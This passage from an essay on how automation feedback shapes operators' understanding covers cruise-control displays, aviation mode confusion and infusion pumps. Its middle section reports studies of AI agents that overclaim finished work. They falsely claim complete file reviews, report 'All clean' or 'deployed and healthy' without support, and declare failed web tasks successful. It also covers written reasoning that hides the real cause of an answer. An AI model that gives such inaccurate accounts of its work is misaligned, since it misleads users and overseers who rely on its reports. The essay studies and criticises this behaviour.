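- *Time to collision*, the distance divided by the difference between the two speeds, set its height. The shape grew taller as the time got shorter.
- *Range rate*, the driver's own speed minus that of the car ahead, set its width.

Headway alone would not be enough, because it does not depend on the speed of the car ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead is also doing 20 metres a second, the gap stays the same. If it is doing only 15, the headway at that moment is still 1.5 seconds, but the cars will collide in 6 seconds unless the car behind brakes. On the screen, the shape would be at the same level in both cases but taller and wider in the dangerous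 one.

The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's limits, so a driver could see the shape approach them before the system ran out of braking power. The display continually and unobtrusively showed how much capacity the controller had left, which the autopilots Norman described did not do.

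Each driver did four 20-minute drives, two with the cruise control available and two without. One drive in each pair included periods of heavy traffic, and the other included periods of rain. In traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds, and the driver's car sped up towards 55 miles an hour. A drive contained up to 44 of these failures, which ranged from barely perceptible to plainly threatening and occurred only if the driver had the system switched on.

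### What the display changed

In traffic, drivers who had the display braked sooner and more often when the system reached its limit. They responded about as quickly to severe failures as to mild ones, whereas drivers without the display took longer to respond to more severe failures. There were five collisions without the display and none with it.

Seppelt and Lee report the collision result as statistically significant (p = 0.025), but their test is unreliable for so few events. If each of the five collisions had been equally likely to occur in either group, all five would have fallen in the same group about one time in 16 (2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06). The evidence would be even weaker if one driver had caused several of the collisions. The braking times are better evidence because they come from many more events and the analysis accounted for repeated measurements from the same driver.

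Seppelt and Lee also sorted 163 times that drivers took over from the cruise control into eight groups, according to how close the cars were and how hard the driver braked. The display made no significant difference to the overall pattern or to the proportion of safe takeovers. It did make a difference in one group of 11 takeovers, in which drivers switched the system off in traffic before the worst braking began. Drivers with the display made nine of these takeovers. This fits the idea that the display helped drivers anticipate the system's limits, but one such difference among eight groups could easily be due to chance.

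The display did not distract drivers. While driving, they listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display answered in an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were just as accurate. The difference in traffic was similar in size but not quite statistically significant. These results count against the view that a display should stay blank until something goes wrong because continuous information would overload the driver. Seppelt and Lee cautioned that not every complicated display would do as well. They credit this display's design, which merged three quantities into one shape that looked threatening when the situation was dangerous.

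In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures. One reason is that drivers mostly switched the cruise control off, so there were only 46 brake responses to compare. The display also showed the problem poorly. Its colour faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to see. A frozen shape is also ambiguous, because the shape barely moves when the cruise control is working well and holding a steady gap. The infusion controller was similarly ambiguous, with one message for both no flow and far too much flow.

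### Whether the drivers understood the system better

Seppelt and Lee recorded how drivers used the cruise control and how they drove. They did not test what the drivers knew about the system or ask how sure they were of that knowledge, so the experiment gives direct evidence about reliance and performance but only indirect evidence about understanding and confidence.

Drivers may have braked better because the screen gave them more information about the road. The shape showed the distance and closing speed of the car ahead, which is useful whether or not any automation is running. The screen also stayed on in the drives without cruise control, and in those drives the drivers who had it kept a more consistent distance. So at least part of the benefit did not depend on understanding the automation. A driver who braked whenever the triangle grew would have avoided collisions without knowing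 that the cruise control had a braking limit.

Drivers knew from the instructions that the shape conveyed speed and distance, but nobody explained that the dashed lines marked the system's limits. Anyone who knew this by the end of the experiment must have worked it out through use, which good feedback should make possible. A few questions at the end would have shown how many drivers had worked it out.

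Some drivers' mistakes with cruise control seem to come from a wrong belief. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study by Nilsson in which drivers approached a stationary queue of cars and did not intervene because they believed the system could deal with it. Showing the closing speed might save such drivers, but they could blame the danger on that particular queue and still believe the system can deal with stationary queues in general.

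### Feedback about reliability

The fading colour in the rain was meant to show how reliable the system was rather than what it was doing. It had little to add, because drivers could see the rain through the windscreen and had already responded by not using the system. Its failure therefore does not show that feedback about reliability is useless.

Even without a display, people adjust their reliance after they see automation fail. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, the failures grew worse during the first half of each period of rain or traffic, then eased in the same steps. For failures of the same size, drivers used the cruise control more while it was getting worse than while it was recovering. The system was equally reliable at both points, so their reliance was too high at one, too low at the other, or both. In Lee and See's terms, trust lagged behind the circumstances. A clear display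 of reliability could help most here, by showing drivers that the system has recovered before they risk finding out for themselves.

According to Seppelt and Lee, an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people relied more appropriately on an automated aid when they knew why it could fail, and also when they got continuous feedback on its performance. But knowing why an aid makes mistakes may also make them easier to excuse, and people may keep using the aid when their own judgement would be better. Such experiments need to include bad aids as well as good ones, because greater reliance after an explanation is an improvement only if the aid is accurate enough to justify it.

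People can also rely on automation too little because they are overconfident in themselves. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict, from five pieces of information, whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult a statistical equation that was right about 77% of the jurors. In three experiments, people seldom consulted it, predicted less accurately than it did, and were highly overconfident. In two of the experiments, feedback on outcomes and on calibration did not reduce their overconfidence. In the third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did reduce it, and people then relied more on the equation and made better judgements.

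This is evidence that changing people's confidence can change how they use an aid, a link that Seppelt and Lee did not measure. But the direction of the change depends on what people are overconfident about. Drivers would presumably use cruise control more if they became less sure of their own braking, and use it less if they became less sure of how it works. Training that makes operators less confident in general could therefore increase or decrease their use of an aid.

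### Complacency as a rival explanation

Complacency can produce the same accidents as poor feedback, because an operator who has stopped looking will miss a trend however clearly the instruments show it. Researchers can test for complacency by keeping the display the same and changing how often the automation fails. Seppelt and Lee cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) and Singh and colleagues (1997) showing that operators neglect failures after the automation has worked consistently for a long time. Poor feedback alone would not explain this, because the display had not become any worse.

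Drivers in Seppelt and Lee's experiment had little chance to become complacent. Up to 44 failures occurred in 12 minutes of traffic or rain, or about one every 16 seconds. A driver who glanced at the screen every ten seconds would have encountered a new failure after every one or two glances. With a real system that failed once in 100 hours of driving, the same driver would glance at the screen 36,000 times for each failure. Hardly anyone would keep that up, and it is not obvious that they should.

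Seppelt and Lee expect that rare failures would make the display more valuable, because drivers would rely more on the cruise control and so be less prepared without the display. This is reasonable if drivers keep looking at the screen or a growing triangle catches their eye, but the benefit could largely disappear if they stop looking. If drivers learn from the display, its advantage should grow over months of use, but if complacency is the bigger problem, the advantage should shrink. Four 20-minute drives are too short to show either change.

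Complacency and misunderstanding can look the same to an observer. Nilsson's drivers did nothing as they approached the stationary queue. If they believed that the system would brake, they may have done nothing even while watching the road attentively. A purely complacent driver would know, and would say if asked, that the system might not brake for a stationary car, but would not be looking when they needed to brake.

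## Users' judgement of AI assistants and agents

Norman wanted automation that would comment on its work as a good first officer does. Language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now comment fluently on nearly anything they do. If silent automation kept pilots and physicians from discovering their mistakes, people who use language models should judge these systems fairly well, provided that the commentary is accurate or users can tell when it isn't.

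An assistant can indicate how sure it is of an answer. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools such as a web browser or code editor, can also report what it did, what it changed and what it failed to do. Software usually logs an agent's actions, so researchers can check its report against the log.

### How sure a model sounds

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. They showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct.

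The 122 people who saw ordinary explanations were little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct only about 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

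Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. To cover the whole range of the models' probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues included more doubtful answers than usual, and the two models were right only 55% and 50% of the time. Someone who had learned from everyday use that a model is usually right would have looked overconfident in this test. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

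A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them recognise wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is fairly direct evidence that a system's output can change people's calibration. The evidence concerns trust calibration, however, because participants judged individual answers and not their own understanding of the model.

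Better calibration did not make the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them had no relevant expertise, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A user who can look things up would probably gain more from knowing which answers to doubt.

The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that models' confidence estimates are still often poorly calibrated, so stating them may mislead users. Matching the wording to a model's confidence helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate.

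### Reports of finished work

People often give an agent a long task, do something else, and come back to a written report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true. They had twelve models review collections of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service's code, and then report what they had covered. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in all at once. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

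| What the agent did | Reviews | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

Even if all 366 reviews in the first row also claimed to be complete, slightly more than half of such claims would have been false. A user who read "I reviewed every file" would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent had.

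The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read part of every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77%, but their users would have known to look further.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better guide to ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked each claim in 435 reports from developers' real sessions with coding agents against the session logs. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported.

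Some of these errors are trivial, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, one agent created four to-do items and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. In a more serious case, an agent reported that a new version of some software was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had been run on the old version. Another agent ran an error-checking program on some code but kept only the line with its totals, which were 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", although the same line can appear when the program has found errors, and a later check did find one. The infusion controller's message was similarly ambiguous, but here the agent discarded the output that would have shown whether the program had found errors.

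Agents that operate websites have a similar problem. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that researchers had altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from a page's text declared the task finished in 99% to 100% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents almost always declared success, their reports could not help a user tell success from failure. The other two declared success in about 65% of runs, but more than half of the runs they declared successful had also failed.

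*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the software they were using. It found more false reports of success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration, so it is unclear whether harder tasks are the main cause of these false reports.

### What users notice

Nobody seems to have measured how often users notice a false report in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues' detailed cases cannot provide a rate, because they include only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong. The cases do show how users can find out. One agent reported that it had fixed a missing database table, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. Like the pilots in Woods and Sarter's review, this user learned of the problem from what the system did rather than what it displayed. Users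 needed a median of three further messages to sort out a challenged claim.

The available figures on what users notice come from small studies. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent's display listed the planned steps and every action, with screenshots.

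In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the browser showed only two.

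The second study compared ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks also differed between the displays, which could account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Steps can look reasonable even when the agent carries them out badly, so participants may have found the flowchart reassuring though it gave them little to check.

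In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
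|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

This is close to the experiment that the pilot studies lacked, because only the display changed and participants rated their confidence in each judgement. The new display saved them some time but did not help them catch more wrong answers. It also seems to have removed their doubts. With the original display, they were less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, but with the new display they were about equally sure.

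Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and the confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero. The new display also relied on the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a green tick even when the log wrongly listed a requirement as met. The study is therefore evidence that presenting an agent's claims more clearly can make people more confident in them, including the false ones. Accurate feedback about what the agent had done might have worked better.

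Two other studies suggest that making users think before they accept an answer helps them judge it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions posed by the AI significantly improved how well people separated correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones, but written explanations did not. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent whose users could inspect, question and redirect each step, and participants used their own knowledge of the subject to catch errors. This takes up the user's time, however, and most of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first group wanted to leave the agent running and do something else.

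### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how AI tools affect their own work. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

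The trial is good evidence of miscalibration, but it does not show that weak feedback was the cause. Becker and colleagues varied whether developers could use AI, not what the tools displayed. No display could have shown developers directly how long the same task would have taken without AI. They may also have mistaken less effort for less time. Their mistake was about the tool's effect on their work, so they could have made it even if they understood the tool well.

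The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% kept tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without it. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but cannot say by how much.

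METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times what it would be without AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overestimate, much as people in the calibration experiments did when they saw their own results. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff could also be overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less.

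### Why a fluent account can be wrong

A first officer who mentions a heavy wing can feel it through the controls, but a language model's report has no such fixed connection to its actions. The model generates the report the same way it generates any other text, and even when it has the log of its actions, nothing guarantees that the report will match the log.

Training may encourage AI assistants to claim they have finished work when they haven't. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that a grader rates highly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if the grader sees a convincing summary but doesn't check the work, a false claim of completeness can earn a higher rating than an honest admission that some files are left. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts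 that looked successful.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, though it is natural to read it as an explanation. Researchers can test for such omissions by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the answer changes to match the hint without the reasoning mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which this happened frequently, and another in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

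*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, describes a different test, in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in a model's reasoning. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If it still advises refusal when the researchers triple the income and change nothing else, low income was probably not the real reason.

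Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative for a difficult calculation than for a judgement the model could make without it. Users usually can't tell which case applies, because the text reads equally well in both.

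Reasons are also harder to check than actions. A log can settle whether an agent opened a file, but not why it skipped one.

### What developers ask of their models

The two best-known sets of published guidelines call for roughly what Norman wanted. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty where it matters, and not to mislead users by making false statements or deliberately leaving out important information. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI's prompting advice also asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results.

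Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for false claims of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's published test results for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it looks for in GPT-5.6.

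Independent evidence of compliance is not encouraging. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Claude Opus 5 had the best record of the twelve models, yet it disclosed the gap in only 41% of the reviews where it had skipped files. The three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 6%. The researchers did not try to judge intent, so these figures don't show that the models broke a rule against deliberate deception, but a user who relies on such a report is misled whether or not the omission was deliberate.

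After o3 made false claims, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. GPT-5.6 came out after that work, but its behaviour in the file reviews doesn't prove that the training was useless, since nobody has tested a version without it. The reviews were long but possible, and a model could learn to admit that it cannot do a task without learning to admit that it stopped halfway through one.

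## What good feedback needs and how to test it

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, want designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Directability is how easily users can redirect the system, and observability is of limited use without it. If a pilot sees that the autopilot is about to do the wrong thing but can only switch it off, he has to take over the whole job while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter would rather let the operator correct part of the plan and leave the rest to the automation.

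But "make it observable" is too vague to guide a designer. Failures in cockpits and operating rooms suggest more specific requirements, some with much better support than others.

### What the system is really doing

A display should show what the system is doing as well as what someone told it to do. A patient-controlled analgesia pump gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. Suppose a nurse programs the pump for morphine at 1 milligram per millilitre but loads a cartridge with 5 milligrams per millilitre. To give 2 milligrams, the pump delivers 2 millilitres, which contain 10 milligrams, but the display reads 2 milligrams. Nothing on the display could show the nurse that the dose is wrong. An AI agent's report of finished work has the same weakness if nobody compares it with the log.

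The requirement that feedback show what the machine is actually doing rests more on logic than on experiments, but it is hard to dispute, because a display that only repeats the command looks the same whether or not the machine carries it out. *SE032*, an aviation safety recommendation, asks manufacturers to design autopilots that alert the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's command. Such feedback is possible only if the system measures the relevant quantity. For example, a pump can't display a drug's concentration if it has no way to measure it.

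Feedback needs to distinguish between very different states, and a single measurement may not do this. The infusion controller in the nitroprusside incident counted drops, so it gave the same message when there was no flow and when the flow was too fast to form drops. The message "no drops detected" would help a little because it is true in both cases, but the controller needs a second measurement, such as the weight of the bag, to tell them apart. The incident and the laboratory tests of the humidifier are good evidence that such ambiguity exists, but neither shows that removing it would correct users' beliefs.

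When a system compensates silently for a problem, operators need a display of how much of its capacity is in use. This requirement probably has the best support. Two of Norman's accident cases illustrate it, and Seppelt and Lee's cruise-control display, which showed drivers the system's limits, helped them brake sooner in traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has also adopted a version of it. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a magazine article on mode confusion, describes FAA guidance that an audible alert may be justified when an autopilot holds a sustained correction or nears its limits. Some specialists call this "bark before bite". The guidance mentions fuel imbalance and uneven thrust among the causes, and these were the problems in Norman's two cases. The FAA made only minor changes in the current version, *Approval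 of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014).

Deciding when the alert should sound is difficult. Suppose a controller can absorb 20 units of disturbance and sounds an alarm at 80% of its capacity. If the disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute, the operator has four minutes before the controller reaches its limit. If it grows by 10 units a minute, the operator has 24 seconds. In rough conditions, when the controller briefly needs 85% of its capacity, the operator gets a false alarm. Woods and Sarter therefore think a single threshold often comes too early or too late, and they want the feedback to escalate in stages. A designer could base the stages on the estimated time to the limit, with a quiet indication at ten minutes and a sound at two, but a few seconds of turbulence would make the estimate fluctuate.

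Woods and Sarter also want an indication when two agents are competing for the same control surface. Such an indication could have helped the Lion Air captain while he was working against MCAS.

### Changes the operator did not order

Rosenkrans quotes a captain's report of a Boeing 737 that flew into another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading. The flight guidance system dropped out of the mode that would have ended the turn. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them.

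A system should make a change like this obvious, but there is good evidence that many do not. Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30% to 40% of changes in the mode annunciations, although a green box briefly highlights each one. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes the pilots had not ordered. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, even though the usual annunciation appeared each time.

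Much less evidence supports the usual remedy. When a waiting mode becomes active, the FAA guidance suggests highlighting the change, for example by boxing and flashing the mode for about ten seconds. This is much like the green box that pilots were already missing. Woods and Sarter argued in 1998 that minor adjustments to the annunciations would probably achieve little. However, the Boeing figure may exaggerate the danger because it does not separate important changes from those the pilot expected.

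An announcement would probably be more useful if it gave the reason for the change, for example that the aircraft was climbing too steeply to hold its speed. A pilot who sees only a new abbreviation has to work out the reason from a mental model that may be wrong.

### What comes next

An operator who can see what the system is about to do can object beforehand. Woods and Sarter use the moving map as their model, because it shows pilots their horizontal route and how it will develop. They wanted an equally good display for climbs and descents, which are harder to draw because height and time matter as well as position. Vertical navigation was the largest category of surprises in their survey of Boeing 737 pilots. This fits the idea that showing what the system will do prevents surprises, but vertical navigation is also more complicated, so the comparison is only suggestive.

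Woods and Sarter want displays to emphasise transitions, future events and patterns that pilots can take in at a glance, without having to read and combine separate codes. They judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. This standard is demanding but right for calibration, because people rarely look for evidence against a belief they have no reason to doubt.

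Boeing researchers tried simplifying the automation along with its display. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, but their experimental design had seven. It described the flight path in words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" and had a "preview line" for targets that pilots entered on the panel. Simplification might improve pilots' understanding more than any display, because they would have fewer modes to understand. But if pilots did better with the new design, it would be hard to tell how much the feedback had helped.

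### Limits and safe practice

Operators also need to know when a system is outside the conditions it was built for. Under Lee and See's account of trust, operators can't adjust their trust to the circumstances if they don't know that the circumstances have changed. But the experimental support is weak, since Seppelt and Lee's fading display did not significantly change how drivers responded to failures in the rain.

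The requirement is also hard to meet, because a system can report only the limits that its designers anticipated. It can detect that its radar is blocked or that two sensors disagree. If it relies on one sensor that gives a plausible but false reading, it cannot detect the error. For such cases, designers can at least tell operators what the system assumes without checking, so operators know what to check themselves.

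No display can teach operators about situations that never arise, so they also need somewhere safe to practise. Woods and Sarter found that airlines struggled to fit training on the automation into shrinking schedules. Some taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest, including the hardest parts, alone in service. A pilot who met three automation surprises a year would take four years to meet a dozen, but an instructor could stage that many in a few simulator sessions. Hospital staff could practise on an infusion pump with a bag of salt water.

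The case for practice is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Calibration training did not always carry over to other tasks, so practice has to include unusual situations. If pilots only rehearse familiar procedures, they may become more confident without understanding the system better.

### What aviation rules require

Aviation regulators now require some of this. The US rule on cockpit equipment, published online in the eCFR, requires the equipment's operationally relevant behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to allow the crew to intervene. Controls and displays must also make the crew aware of the effects of their own actions if safe operation depends on it. EASA, the European regulator, has a nearly identical rule. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which gives guidance on complying with the US rule, aims to reduce design-related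 errors and help crews catch those that still occur.

The wording doesn't specify who must be able to predict the equipment's behavior, which matters because MCAS was predictable to its designers but not to pilots. The clause on awareness applies only to the effects of the crew's actions, so a mode change that nobody commanded is covered only by the general wording about predictability.

In an older policy memo on autopilots, the FAA expected pilots to be aware when an autopilot was not performing safely, and it accepted that this awareness could come from training and procedures or from a dedicated alert. On that reading, a manufacturer could meet the requirement without adding any feedback, leaving the crew to notice the problem themselves. The memo also quotes guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the autopilot "at all times", which is more than Bainbridge thought people could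 manage.

### Alarm overload and other costs

Meeting each requirement with a separate light or sound will probably make matters worse. If an alarm goes off falsely once in 1,000 hours, and the fault it detects occurs once in 10,000, ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator with 40 such alarms gets a false alarm every 25 hours on average, and could reasonably assume that the next one is false too. Woods and Sarter therefore warn against adding indications one at a time as problems come up. Each addition may be sensible on its own, but together they make it harder for the crew to find the information that matters.

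Badly timed feedback can be as harmful as too much feedback, because it tends to add work when operators are busiest, as the heart-surgery monitor did. Woods and Sarter give the example of a tone that sounds whenever the automation adjusts the aircraft's trim. In routine flight it would sound too often, and in an emergency the crew would mostly want to silence it. Cockpit guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) advises designers to use sound judiciously, because several similar tones can confuse pilots and add to their workload.

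A display can also raise operators' confidence without improving their understanding, as the redesigned display for a web-browsing agent seems to have done. Designers can't detect this problem by asking users whether they understand the system better. Relying on the answers could even lead designers to choose the most misleading version, if it makes users feel best informed.

### Continuous display, alert or explanation

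Continuous displays suit gradually changing quantities whose trend matters, such as how hard an autopilot is working. They don't interrupt anyone, but they help only if someone looks. In another report that Rosenkrans quotes, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the cockpit controls when he accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Neither pilot immediately noticed the slow climb in the light turbulence, although they had altimeters in front of them. An alert sounded when they were 250 feet too high.

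Alerts are therefore better for conditions that the operator must know about soon. The U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance sorts alerts by urgency. A "warning" requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, while a "caution" requires immediate awareness but allows a later response. An "advisory" requires awareness and may not need any response.

Explanations on request suit details that would clutter the screen, such as how the flight management system calculated a descent path. Under the guidance, checklists and detailed system information similarly stay hidden until the crew selects them or the phase of flight requires them. But people ask for an explanation only if they know there is something they don't understand. The physicians who thought the humidifier was simple would have had no reason to press a help button. Operators who don't suspect a gap in their understanding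 need a continuous display or an alert that conflicts with what they expect.

### Redesigning the infusion controller

The most dangerous fault of the infusion controller in the nitroprusside incident was mechanical, so a valve that closed whenever the power went off would do more good than any display. If a hospital had to keep the original mechanism, a scale that weighed the bag could supply much of the missing information. In the hypothetical redesign below, the scale and display run on a battery after the user presses "off".

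| What is happening | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Drug flowing as set | Target rate | Set to 10 drops a minute, counting 10. Regulator at 40% of its range. Bag will last 4 hours |
| Stopcock closed | Alarm and no-flow message | Alarm. No drops, bag weight steady. Check for a closed stopcock |
| Drug flowing too fast to form drops | Same alarm and message | Urgent alarm. No separate drops, bag emptying fast. Clamp the tube |
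| Controller off, drug still flowing | Blank | Urgent alarm. Controller off, bag still emptying. Clamp the tube |

In normal use, the physician can compare the set rate with the measured rate and see how hard the controller is working to maintain the set rate. When an alarm sounds, the display shows the measurements that triggered it, so a physician who doubts the suggested cause can look for another. A page available on request could explain how the drop counter works and when it fails.

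The scale would cause some false alarms of its own, because people bump into drip stands. The controller could reduce them by waiting until the bag had lost weight steadily for 20 seconds. But if unregulated flow would empty the 250-millilitre bag in ten minutes, the patient would receive about 8 millilitres during the wait, at least eight minutes' supply at the rate the physician had set. Waiting only 5 seconds would reduce this to about 2 millilitres, but more bumps would set off the alarm. To choose between the two delays, the designer would have to find out how often staff bump the stand and how they respond after several false alarms.

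### The painkiller pump

Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues tested a redesign of the Abbott Lifecare 4100, a pump for patient-controlled analgesia. In *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety*, Vicente writes that this model accounted for about 75% of that use in the United States, and that several patients had reportedly died after someone programmed the wrong drug concentration. The new design needed at most 12 screens instead of 27, showed users where they were in the programming sequence, gave better feedback on their commands and made errors easier to correct.

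In one experiment, twelve student nurses each did six programming tasks with a simulation of the old design and six with a prototype of the new one. They were significantly faster with the new design (F(1,11) = 6.85, p < 0.025) and rated it as less mentally demanding. They also made fewer errors, but the evidence for this is weaker because the result (χ² = 3.33) was significant only on a one-tailed test, a test for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

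Another experiment used professional nurses, who had on average more than five years' experience with the old design and only half an hour with the new one. Vicente reports that they made some concentration errors with the old design but none with the new one, even though their experience should have favoured the old design. He concludes that negligence and incompetence do not cause these errors, because if they did, changing the device would have made no difference.

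A reply to Vicente published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2000) objects that nurses must still enter the correct concentration, whatever the screen looks like, and will sometimes enter the wrong one. Both sides could be right. Clearer screens can make such mistakes rarer, but a pump that cannot check what is in the cartridge will display the wrong concentration whenever the nurse enters it.

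The experiments do not test the claim about calibration. Vicente's group changed the number of steps, the labels and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed. They also measured programming errors, not what nurses believed about the pump or how sure they were. *Graphical user interface simplifies infusion pump programming* describes a redesigned syringe pump that displayed its operating state in more than one place. Anaesthesia residents made fewer programming errors with it than with a commercial pump, but it also took fewer keystrokes to program, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed there either.

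### Testing what operators know

A test of feedback should start with the device, before any operator has made a mistake with it. Engineers can list the system's states and look for pairs that have the same display but respond differently to the same action. The humidifier's two modes would be one such pair. For complicated systems, software can search for them. Rosenkrans describes how researchers from NASA and Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, mathematically analyzed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Their partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode.

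The next step is to find out what operators believe and how sure they are.

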